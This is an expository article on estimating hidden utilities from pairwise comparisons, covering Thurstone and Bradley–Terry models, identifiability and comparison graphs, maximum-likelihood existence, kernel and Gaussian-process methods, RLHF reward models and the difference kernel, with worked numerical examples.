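# Learning utilities from pairwise comparisons: identifiability and kernel models

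## Hidden utilities, pairwise comparisons and kernels

Preference learning is the estimation of what people value from the choices they make. Its most common data are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks the one they like better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on answers from several language models. The question was whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that recent sources are worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

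We can't tell from that single choice whether the person cared about the right name, the warning, the full sentence, or some mixture of these. Someone who collects thousands of such choices hopes to find a rule behind them that also predicts new comparisons, including those between new options, with a reliable margin of error for each prediction.

Preferences are usually modelled with a utility, an unobserved number for each option, such that people tend to prefer options with higher numbers. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives the classical condition for a perfectly consistent chooser. With finitely many options, a utility function exists exactly when the chooser never ranks both x above y and y above x, and when x is not better than y whenever x is not better than z and z is not better than y. Even then the utility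 is only ordinal, because any increasing transformation of it ranks the options in the same way. Consistent choices therefore reveal the order of the options but not the distances between their utilities, which are learned from inconsistent choices.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person perceives each option's strength with some error and picks whichever seems stronger at that moment. This is a random-utility model. Write u(A) for the utility of option A and ε(A) for the error. The person picks A over B when u(A) + ε(A) exceeds u(B) + ε(B), which is the same as ε(B) − ε(A) being smaller than u(A) − u(B). If the errors have the same distribution for every option and are independent, then

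P(A preferred to B) = F(u(A) − u(B)),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between two errors. The probability depends on the options only through the utility difference. F is the link function, the increasing function that turns a utility difference into a probability. (Many statistics texts give that name to its inverse.)

The link function depends on the distribution of the errors, which Thurstone assumed to be Gaussian. Suppose GPT-4's answer has utility 1.5, Flan-T5-XXL's has utility 0.5, and each error has variance 1. The difference of the errors then has variance 2, so the probability of choosing GPT-4's answer is Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76, where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function.

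The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function instead:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

The same utility difference of 1 now gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. If we define the "strength" of A as s(A) = exp(u(A)), the formula becomes s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) introduces the model in this form. Ernst Zermelo developed the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

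The logistic form also follows from Thurstone's set-up, with errors from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities. Under Gumbel errors, the perceived value of A falls below x with probability exp(−s(A)·exp(−x)). To find how often A wins, multiply the density of A's perceived value at x by the probability that B's value lies below x, and integrate over x. The integrand is

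s(A) · exp(−x) · exp(−(s(A) + s(B)) · exp(−x)),

which is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)) times another Gumbel density, and that density integrates to one. Hamilton and colleagues credit Thompson and Singh (1967) with a psychological reading of the two cases. If a sensation is the average of a great many small stimuli, the errors are approximately Gaussian and Thurstone's model follows. If it is the maximum of them, Bradley–Terry follows.

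In practice the choice between the two seldom matters much, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. Even the gap between 0.76 and 0.73 is partly due to the different scales of the errors. A standard Gumbel error has a standard deviation of about 1.28, and Gaussian errors with the same standard deviation would lower Thurstone's figure to 0.71.

The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. I. J. Good showed in 1955 that this property alone is enough to derive the model. Whether real choices satisfy it has to be tested with data.

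The same family of models spread well beyond psychology. Stanford's online textbook on learning from human preferences traces it through Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom and Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on the econometrics of discrete choice to the training of language models.

### Identifiability and sample size

Suppose answers A and B are compared ten times and A wins seven. Under Bradley–Terry, the estimated utility difference is ln(7/3), about 0.85, with a standard error of 0.69. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 2.2, so ten comparisons are too few to tell which answer is better. With 700 wins out of 1,000, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 0.71 and 0.98.

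A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, so that two different values could not produce the same distribution. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population behind the data. If a quantity is not identifiable, no estimator can converge on its true value, however large the sample. *A general theory of identification* (2020) quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined "identifiability" in 1949, as wanting a "clear separation" between the variability of finite samples and the limits that remain with infinitely many observations.

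Lewbel's history of identifiability includes an example from 1915, when Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifting demand. More sales records of the same kind would have made the estimate of the supply curve more precise, but would not have revealed the demand curve.

The best-known limit of pairwise comparisons is that they carry information about utility differences but not about the absolute level of utility. The estimated differences also depend on the model. Suppose A beats B in 73.1% of an unlimited number of comparisons. Bradley–Terry converts that percentage into a utility difference of 1, while Thurstone's model with unit-variance errors converts it into 0.87. Unlimited data on this one pair determine only the percentage, and the size of the utility difference depends on the link function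 we assume. Lewbel makes the general point that identification always requires a model, even in a purely experimental setting. Anyone interpreting a number from a fitted utility therefore needs to know whether unlimited data would determine it, whether the actual sample is large enough to support it, and how much of it came from the assumptions.

### Kernels: carrying information from one option to another

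If every option has its own separate utility, comparisons among existing options don't help predict the utility of a new one. To make that prediction, a model needs a measure of how similar options are, which a kernel provides. In *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) informally describe a kernel as a function that takes two inputs and returns their similarity.

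Take three answers to one question and describe each only by its length: A has 100 words, B has 200 and C has 400. The squared-exponential kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where the length-scale ℓ sets the distance over which similarity fades. With ℓ = 100 words the similarities are as follows.

| | A (100 words) | B (200 words) | C (400 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
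| B | 0.61 | 1 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1 |

A table of similarities is a kernel only if, for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any weights c₁, …, cₙ, positive or negative, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j is at least zero. This condition, called positive definiteness, lets the table serve both as a set of inner products and as a table of covariances. The inputs don't have to be numbers, and there are kernels for text, graphs and molecules.

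A kernel also generates a space of functions. If we fix one input, say A, and let the other vary, we get the function k(·, A), a bump centred on 100 words. Weighted sums of such bumps, f = Σ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ), together with the limits of such sums, form the reproducing-kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each kernel has exactly one RKHS. The space is called "reproducing" because the inner product of any function f in the space with k(·, x) is the value f(x). The squared norm of the weighted sum above is Σ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), over all i and j.

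The norm measures a function's complexity, as the three answers illustrate. The smallest squared norm among functions that equal 1 at both A and B is 1.24, but it rises to 5.08, about four times as large, if the function must equal 1 at A and −1 at B, because the kernel treats these answers as similar. For A and C, which the kernel treats as nearly unrelated, the minimums are 1.98 and 2.02, so whether the two values agree hardly matters. Kanagawa and colleagues give a more formal version for the Matérn kernels, a widely used family with adjustable smoothness. Under suitable conditions, the squared norm is equivalent, up to constants, to the total squared size of the function and its derivatives up to a fixed order.

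Fitting then becomes a trade-off. Suppose for the moment that people give noisy scores y₁, …, yₙ to options x₁, …, xₙ, which is simpler than comparing them. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f in the RKHS that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

The first term measures misfit, the second complexity, and the constant λ > 0 sets the exchange rate. The search runs over a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, which looks hopeless to compute. The representer theorem removes the difficulty. The best fit always has the form

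f = α₁k(·, x₁) + … + αₙk(·, xₙ),

a weighted sum of kernel values at the data, so only n numbers remain to find.

The proof splits any candidate f into a linear combination of k(·, x₁), …, k(·, xₙ) and a part orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the value of the orthogonal part at xᵢ is its inner product with k(·, xᵢ), which is zero. The orthogonal part therefore adds to the norm without changing the misfit, so the best fit cannot contain it. This argument requires only that the misfit depend on f through its values at the data points, so the theorem also holds for comparisons, where a Bradley–Terry likelihood replaces the squared misfit used for scores.

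### Gaussian processes: the same kernel with a margin of error

Kernel ridge regression returns a single function. Bayesian inference requires a distribution over functions, which the same kernel can define through a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a covariance function specify it. Modellers often set the mean to zero, and the covariance function is a kernel. With the table above as the covariance, the utilities of A and B have a correlation of 0.61 before any data are observed, and those of A and C are almost independent.

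Data turn this prior into a posterior, the distribution over the unknown function after taking the observations into account. For noisy scores with Gaussian error of variance σ² and a zero prior mean, the posterior is again a Gaussian process, with

mean at x = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

variance at x = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

K is the table of kernel values among the observed options, I is the identity matrix, y is the list of scores, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each observed option. Suppose raters score answer A at 1 and answer C at 0, with σ² = 0.1, and nobody scores B. The posterior mean at B is 0.55, which is A's score discounted because B only partly resembles A. The standard deviation at B falls from 1 before the data to 0.81 after, while at A it falls to 0.30.

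Kernel ridge regression with λ = σ²/n gives the same 0.55. This equivalence, which George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba published in 1970, holds for every kernel and dataset. The margin of error also has a non-Bayesian interpretation. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, at a new point, the square root of the sum of the posterior variance and σ² equals the largest error the ridge fit can make on any function-plus-noise whose combined norm is at most 1.

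The two views differ when the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions. A random draw from the Gaussian process then almost surely lies outside the RKHS, because draws are rougher than the functions in it, while the posterior mean lies inside. Ridge regression with a suitable λ can still converge at the best possible rate to some functions outside the RKHS, which makes this difference less important.

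The scores y do not appear in the variance formula, so the margin of error depends only on where the observations are, the kernel and σ². If the kernel describes the person's taste poorly, surprising scores will not widen the margin unless the modeller re-estimates the kernel's settings. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe the common method, which picks the settings that make the observed data most probable.

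A comparison records only which item won, rather than a noisy score, so neither the likelihood nor the posterior is Gaussian. With Thurstone's link, the posterior has a known skewed form that software can sample from directly, but with the logistic link it has no closed form, so modellers approximate it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most prominent use of these models today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from human judgments. Liu and colleagues describe three stages. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts paired with good human-written responses. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the engineers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives response y to prompt x a numerical score r(x, y). They usually fit a Bradley–Terry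 model, choosing r to maximise the sum of log F(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all comparisons, where F is the logistic function. In the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its distribution of responses has moved from that of the fine-tuned model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and strong optimisation can move the language model towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

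The simplest reward model in this literature is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of numbers that a network computes for the prompt and response together (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). If φ is fixed, this is a kernel model whose kernel is the inner product φ(x, y)·φ(x′, y′), and the results on norms, weighted sums and posteriors apply directly. However, engineers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, which changes the features and therefore the similarities between responses.

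## Four items and their comparisons: which utility differences the data determine

Raters compare item A with item B 100 times and choose A 73 times. They also compare C with D 100 times and choose C 88 times. Nobody compares an item from one pair with an item from the other. Under Bradley–Terry, the estimated utility difference is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so

u(A) − u(B) ≈ ln(73/27) = 0.99

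u(C) − u(D) ≈ ln(88/12) = 1.99.

These results don't determine the utility difference between A and C. Utilities of 1, 0, 2 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit the data well, and imply that A would beat C 27% of the time. Subtracting 5 from the utilities of both C and D leaves the fit unchanged, but A would now beat C 98% of the time. More comparisons within the two pairs won't help. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out more generally that no amount of data can rank items from different groups if raters never compare across the groups.

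### One free constant for each connected group

Adding the same constant c to every utility changes no choice probability, because

F((u(i) + c) − (u(j) + c)) = F(u(i) − u(j)).

In the comparison graph, the nodes are the items and an edge joins any two items that raters have compared. Here the graph has two disconnected parts, {A, B} and {C, D}. Each comparison is between items in the same part, so for any link function F, we can add one constant to the utilities of A and B and a different constant to those of C and D without changing any probability in the data.

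There are no further free constants. Suppose two sets of utilities, u and v, give the same probability for every compared pair. Since F is strictly increasing, u(i) − u(j) = v(i) − v(j) for every edge between items i and j, so v − u has the same value at both ends of the edge. A path of edges joins any two items in a connected part, so v − u is constant across that part. Unlimited data therefore determine every utility difference within a part and none between parts.

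A weighted graph Laplacian matrix expresses the same fact compactly. Each edge has weight w = n·p·(1 − p), where n is the number of comparisons and p is the win rate. The matrix has −w in the cell for each compared pair, and each diagonal entry is the sum of the weights on that item's edges.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.7 | −19.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −19.7 | 19.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10.6 | −10.6 |
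| D | 0 | 0 | −10.6 | 10.6 |

This matrix L describes the curvature of the log-likelihood at the estimate. The curvature in a direction x of the utilities is xᵀLx, the sum of w(xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the edges. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, use this formula to find the null space, the set of directions in which the likelihood is flat. The sum is zero only if x takes equal values at the two ends of every edge. For our four items, the null space consists of all combinations of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), one direction for each free constant.

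### Joining the two pairs

Now suppose raters compare B with C 100 times and choose each 50 times. The new edge has weight 25, so moving C and D together, the direction (0, 0, 1, 1), now has curvature 25 instead of 0. Only (1, 1, 1, 1) remains in the null space, and the data determine all six utility differences. In particular,

u(A) − u(D) ≈ 0.99 + 0 + 1.99 = 2.99,

which predicts that A would beat D 95% of the time.

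Nobody has compared A with D, so this prediction relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that odds multiply along a chain. Thurstone's model, fitted to the same three win rates, predicts 96%. The two predictions are close, but only direct comparisons of A with D could show whether either is right.

The sampling error also accumulates along the chain. The variance of an estimated log-odds is approximately one over the number of wins plus one over the number of losses, which is the same as 1/w. The three comparisons are independent, so their variances add:

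0.0507 + 0.0400 + 0.0947 = 0.1854.

The standard deviation of u(A) − u(D) is 0.43. Its 95% interval runs from 2.1 to 3.8, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 90% to 98%.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026) explain this sum in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* with an analogy to electrical networks. Each edge is a resistor with resistance 1/w, and the variance of an estimated difference is approximately the effective resistance between the two items. Resistances add in series, as they did above, while conductances add in parallel. If raters also compared A with D 100 times and A won about 95, those comparisons alone would give a variance of 0.22, and combining both routes would reduce it to 0.10. Lopsided comparisons are less informative about the log-odds, so 100 comparisons split 95 to 5 give a larger variance than 100 split 50 to 50.

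Resistance also describes what happens with many items. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that when raters compare each pair on the graph many times, the best achievable relative error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors. Han and colleagues bound the error for each pair separately. Their bound has one term for the resistance between the two items and another for the connectivity of the whole graph. In a well-connected graph where no pair meets more than once, the resistance between two items depends mainly on how many opponents each has had, so an item with few comparisons has imprecise differences from all the others. (For models that share information between items, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison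 Data?*, use a more general notion of connectivity.)

### When the best estimate is infinite

A connected graph makes the differences identifiable, but a finite sample may still have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose B had won all 100 comparisons with C. The likelihood of that result, F(u(B) − u(C))¹⁰⁰, keeps rising towards 1 as the difference grows, so no finite difference maximises it. The sample supports a lower limit on the difference but no upper limit. If B's true win rate were below 97%, B would win all 100 comparisons less than 5% of the time, so the difference is probably at least 3.5.

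Once we fix the free constant, a unique finite estimate exists exactly when, however we split the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from winner to loser for every result, we can follow arrows from every item to every other. The clean sweep fails this condition because no arrow leads from {C, D} back to {A, B}. When the condition fails, some estimated probabilities equal 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan describe in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Thurstone's model has the same problem, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014).

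Statisticians usually credit the condition to Lester Ford, who published it in 1957, but it goes back to Zermelo's 1929 chess paper, *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, which some historians date to 1928. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo divided any tournament into "prime" tournaments. Every player outside a prime tournament has lost all games against its members, won all of them, or played none. Ford rediscovered part of this, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper, and stated the condition more cleanly.

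Zermelo's version is more informative when the condition fails. In the clean sweep, {A, B} and {C, D} are the prime tournaments. The estimated utility differences within them, 0.99 and 1.99, remain valid, and only the differences between the two groups are infinite.

Clean sweeps are common in small samples. With a true difference of 3, B would win ten comparisons out of ten about 62% of the time. Bong and Rinaldo give a condition that one can check before collecting results, given a rough idea of the utilities. If the second-smallest eigenvalue of the expected Laplacian is at least 2 ln(d), where d is the number of items, the probability of having no finite estimate is at most 2/√d. This bound is 2% for 10,000 items, but it is 100% for four items and so is useless there.

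One remedy is to adjust the table of wins and losses slightly so that the arrows always connect, as *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* proposes. Another is to put a prior on the utilities. Glickman notes that a proper prior, one whose total probability is 1, always gives a posterior, even when a player has won every game or groups of players have never played each other.

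The prior determines whatever the data leave undetermined. If each utility in the two separate pairs has an independent standard Gaussian prior, and comparisons within the pairs continue until the differences of 1 and 2 are exact, the posterior for u(A) − u(C) has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. These comparisons carry no information about the average utility of each pair, so the averages keep their prior distributions however many comparisons are made. The −0.5 therefore depends on the prior, though a user who saw only the output could easily think the data had established it.

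### Fixing the constant

Even with a connected graph, software has to choose among solutions that differ by an added constant. It usually sets either one item's utility or the sum of all utilities to zero. Zermelo fixed the sum of the strengths exp(u), which gives different utilities from the modern sum-to-zero rule. For the four items, joined by the comparison of B with C, the estimates and standard errors are as follows.

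| | D at zero | A at zero | Sum at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.99 ± 0.43 | 0 | 1.24 ± 0.21 |
| B | 1.99 ± 0.37 | −0.99 ± 0.23 | 0.25 ± 0.14 |
| C | 1.99 ± 0.31 | −0.99 ± 0.30 | 0.25 ± 0.14 |
| D | 0 | −2.99 ± 0.43 | −1.74 ± 0.26 |
| A − B | 0.99 ± 0.23 | 0.99 ± 0.23 | 0.99 ± 0.23 |
| A − D | 2.99 ± 0.43 | 2.99 ± 0.43 | 2.99 ± 0.43 |

The error bar of a single item changes with the convention because it is the error bar of a difference. When D's utility is set to zero, the 0.43 beside A is the uncertainty of A's utility relative to D's. When the utilities are set to sum to zero, the 0.21 is the uncertainty of A's utility relative to the average of all four items. The differences in the last two rows and their error bars are the same in every column.

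Wu and colleagues describe an example from a survey of favourite online activities at Carnegie Mellon University during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 activities. A popular software package set the utility of "Virtual Meeting" to zero because it came first in the dataset. Only eight comparisons involved that activity, so all the others had very wide error bars. Making the utilities sum to zero instead moved most of the uncertainty to "Virtual Meeting", which had caused it. Wu and colleagues prove that this convention minimises the total variance of the individual utilities, and they recommend it.

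It is a sensible default for a chart, but comparing two items by their individual error bars is still unsafe. The difference between A and B is more than four standard errors from zero, yet their 95% intervals overlap when D is set to zero, which wrongly suggests that the data can't separate them. The intervals don't overlap when the sum is set to zero. Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, uses such overlaps to calculate the range of ranks each model could have. Applied to our four items, that rule would tie A with B when D is zero and separate them when the sum is zero. An interval for the difference itself avoids the problem.

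### How noise reveals the size of a difference

Perfectly consistent choices determine only the order of the options, so utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would produce the same answers as utilities of 100, 2, 1.9 and 0. We can infer the utility differences from mistakes, because people make more of them when two options are close. B beat A 27 times and D beat C 12 times, which implies that C and D are further apart than A and B.

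The unit of measurement is the noise. If we double every utility and also double the errors in people's judgments, all the probabilities stay the same, so comparisons can determine a utility difference only relative to the size of the errors. Bradley–Terry fixes the unit by assuming logistic noise with a scale of 1. (If some items attract noisier judgments than others, a single unit no longer suffices.)

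*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for an agent that collects rewards as it moves between states. Raters compare stretches of behaviour by their total reward. If the noise is logistic with a known scale, the comparison probabilities for all possible stretches determine the reward of every possible move exactly. Noiseless comparisons never determine the scale of the rewards, and in some environments they determine little more than the rewards' order.

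The noisy comparisons leave no constant free, because they include comparisons with an empty stretch of behaviour, whose total reward is zero by definition. This gives the other rewards a fixed reference point. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having infinite data.

Knowing only the order of the utilities can lead to bad decisions when outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example with a safe action, worth 0, and a risky action that is equally likely to lead to a loss of 10 or a win. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes show that people prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. The risky action is worthwhile only if the win is worth more than 10, which can't be determined from the order.

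If the noise were logistic with a known scale, the choice frequencies would in principle identify the value of the win. In practice, if the scale is 1, people would choose the safe outcome over a win worth 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a win worth 11 about once in 59,900. Distinguishing the two values would take tens of thousands of answers and the assumption that the logistic formula holds exactly at its extremes. Asking people about the gamble itself would be far easier. As Skalse and colleagues note, even noiseless preferences between gambles determine a utility up to a constant and a positive scale.

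### Linear utilities: predicting choices and recovering weights

So far each item has had its own utility, unrelated to the others. A linear utility, u(x) = w·φ(x), links the items through shared features, as the simplest reward models do. Liu and colleagues note that fitting this model under Bradley–Terry is logistic regression on feature differences, and that w is identifiable only along directions that change some utility difference.

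In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study how many comparisons such a model needs. They assume that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They distinguish the goal of predicting which option in a new pair has the higher utility from the goal of recovering the weights.

Without noise, prediction is efficient. If the new pairs come from the same distribution as the old ones, the number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to the number of features and to the inverse of the tolerated error rate. With noise, Ge and colleagues prove that no method can be efficient for every distribution of pairs. Their proof uses a distribution that always produces the same nearly tied pair. For example, if the utility difference is 0.01, the better option wins 50.25% of the time, and identifying it takes about 150,000 comparisons.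 This is a worst case, and mistakes about near-ties lose little utility. Ge and colleagues also show that prediction is efficient under both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone noise when the distribution spreads the options out enough.

Recovering the weights can be impossible even without noise. Suppose the features are accuracy and politeness, and the second answer in every pair is better on both. Any non-negative weights predict that people will choose the second answer, so the choices don't show which weights are right. A model could predict every such comparison correctly and still have no basis for predicting the choice when one answer is more accurate and the other more polite.

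If the noise distribution is known, however, the win rate determines the weights. For example, if the second answer is better by 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on politeness, then under Bradley–Terry it wins 55% of the time when only politeness counts, 62% when the two weights are equal and 69% when only accuracy counts. Estimating the weights precisely takes many comparisons. With equal weights, the estimated weight on accuracy has a standard error of 0.34 after 100 comparisons and 0.03 after 10,000.

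With several features, the pairs also have to vary in enough directions. Building on earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, Ge and colleagues show that with suitable noise the maximum-likelihood weights approach the true ones at a rate of about √(m/n), for m features and n comparisons. They measure the error by the matrix

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ) − φ(xᵢ′))(φ(xᵢ) − φ(xᵢ′))ᵀ,

which counts an error in the weights only to the extent that it changes utility differences among the compared pairs. If each item has its own indicator feature, this matrix is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, with each edge weighted by its share of the comparisons. Directions in its null space are therefore free for the same reason as the constants in the four-item example. If the smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant, the weights themselves converge at the same rate.

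The results are better when the learner can choose the pairs. Without noise, it can run a binary search, asking each time about a pair that divides the remaining possible weights roughly in half. With two features, ten answers narrow the weight on accuracy to about a thousandth of its original range. With noise, the learner repeats each question and takes the majority answer, but as the search narrows, the two options become nearly equal in utility and the answers become nearly random. For two features and an error of 0.05, Ge and colleagues give a bound on the order of 6,400 questions, multiplied by a factor that depends on the required confidence.

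Ge and colleagues argue that RLHF resembles this setting because developers select the pairs before collecting judgments. The resemblance is only partial, since the algorithms of Ge and colleagues choose each pair based on earlier judgments and require options with a specified difference in features. Such options are much harder to construct for written answers than for points in a vector space.

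## The difference kernel: from a kernel on items to a kernel on pairs

A kernel on items measures how similar two answers are, but each observation in a comparison dataset involves a pair of answers. Learning from comparisons therefore requires a measure of how informative the result for one pair is about the result for another. The kernel on items determines this measure. From here on, f is the utility function, as in most of the kernel literature, and u, u′, v and v′ are items.

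### Two derivations

Give f a Gaussian process prior with mean zero and covariance k, and take two utility differences, f(u) − f(u′) and f(v) − f(v′). Covariance is linear in each argument, so the covariance of the two differences splits into four covariances between single utilities. Each of these is a value of k, which gives

k_D(z, z′) = k(u, v) + k(u′, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(u′, v),

where z is the pair (u, u′) and z′ is the pair (v, v′).

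This is the difference kernel. Its inputs are pairs of items, and its value is the prior covariance of their utility differences.

The second derivation uses features instead of probability. Any kernel is an inner product of features, k(u, v) = φ(u)·φ(v), though there may be infinitely many of them. If we represent the pair (u, u′) by the feature difference φ(u) − φ(u′), the inner product of two such differences expands into the same four terms. So k_D is an inner product, and therefore positive definite. For a linear reward model with fixed features, k_D is the inner product of the feature differences that logistic regression takes as its inputs.

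The kernel has several names. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, call it the preference kernel, and Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, call it the dueling kernel. *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (2020) lists it as the "ranking" kernel, alongside others that include kernels built from products of item kernels.

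Some people call k_D additive because it is a signed sum of four item-kernel values rather than a product of them. This doesn't mean that the utility is a sum of separate values for features such as accuracy and politeness. If k is a squared-exponential kernel on accuracy and politeness together, f can make politeness valuable only in accurate answers, and k_D allows this too. The utility is additive over these features only if k is a sum of one kernel for accuracy and another for politeness.

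### A worked case

The answers of 100, 200 and 400 words from the earlier table lie at the points 0, 1 and 3 on a line if we measure length in hundreds of words above the shortest. With k = exp(−d²/2) for items a distance d apart, their similarities to three decimals are k(0, 1) = 0.607, k(1, 3) = 0.135 and k(0, 3) = 0.011.

The prior variance of f(0) − f(1) is 1 + 1 − 2(0.607) = 0.787. For f(0) − f(3) it is 1.978, almost the 2 that we would get from two independent utilities. The covariance of these differences is

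k(0, 0) + k(1, 3) − k(0, 3) − k(1, 0) = 0.518.

The full table for the three pairs is as follows.

| | f(0) − f(1) | f(1) − f(3) | f(0) − f(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(0) − f(1) | 0.787 | −0.269 | 0.518 |
| f(1) − f(3) | −0.269 | 1.729 | 1.460 |
| f(0) − f(3) | 0.518 | 1.460 | 1.978 |

The correlation between the first and last differences is 0.41, so evidence that item 0 beats item 1 is also moderate evidence that item 0 beats item 3. The value −0.269 is negative because item 0 being better than item 1 suggests that item 1 is bad, which makes item 1 less likely to beat item 3.

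In every row, the last number is the sum of the other two, because f(0) − f(3) is the sum of the other two differences. The table therefore has rank 2, although it covers three pairs. In general, if n comparisons cover m items and the comparison graph has c connected parts, the n-by-n table of k_D has rank at most m − c. With 1,000 comparisons of 20 items, the table has a million entries but a rank of at most 19, so calculating with the items usually takes less computation than calculating with the pairs.

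### Preference learning as classification

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used this kernel to turn preference learning into ordinary classification. It started from Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani's 2005 model, which combines Thurstone's Gaussian errors with a Gaussian process prior on the utility f. If we measure utility in units where the difference of two errors has variance 1, the probability that u beats v is Φ(f(u) − f(v)).

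Let h(u, v) = f(u) − f(v). The probability becomes Φ(h(u, v)), which is the formula for Gaussian process classification with a probit link. The input is the pair (u, v), the label is 1 if the first item won and 0 if it lost, and h has a Gaussian process prior with covariance k_D. Any program for Gaussian process classification that accepts a custom kernel can therefore learn preferences. Houlsby and colleagues had developed a method for choosing the most informative example to label next, and this equivalence let them use it to choose the next comparison. The same argument works for Bradley–Terry, with logistic classification in place of probit.

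A generic classifier doesn't account for the fact that (u, v) and (v, u) are the same comparison with the items swapped. Suppose we join the two items into one vector and apply a squared-exponential kernel to it. The prior covariance between h(0, 1) and h(1, 0) is then exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, so observing item 0 beat item 1 would raise the estimated probability that item 1 beats item 0 when item 1 comes first. Under k_D the covariance is −0.787 and the correlation is exactly −1, so the two probabilities always add up to 1.

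For the same reason, we can safely write every comparison with the winner first. Benavoli and colleagues set out the data this way, so every label is 1. A generic classifier could fit such data perfectly by always predicting 1, but a difference function can't, because raising h(u, v) lowers h(v, u) by the same amount. But many classification programs add an intercept to h by default, which gives a bonus to whichever item comes first. An intercept can help measure whether raters favour the first answer they see, but it should not be part of a utility.

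### Every function in the space comes from a utility

If we fix one pair (v, v′), the function k_D(·, (v, v′)) takes the value g(u) − g(u′) at the pair (u, u′), where g = k(·, v) − k(·, v′). It is itself a utility difference. Every function of this kind satisfies

h(u, v) + h(v, w) = h(u, w)

for any three items. Weighted sums of such functions satisfy the equation too, and so do limits of those sums, because convergence in an RKHS implies convergence at every point. The equation therefore holds throughout the RKHS of k_D.

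Setting all three items equal gives h(u, u) = 0, and setting w = u then gives h(u, v) = −h(v, u), so every function in the space is antisymmetric. It is also transitive, since if h(u, v) and h(v, w) are both positive, their sum h(u, w) is positive. Benavoli and colleagues point out that functions drawn from the Gaussian process also satisfy negative transitivity, which means that if u beats w, then any third item v loses to u, beats w, or both. This follows from the same equation, because if h(u, w) is positive, at least one of h(u, v) and h(v, w) must be positive.

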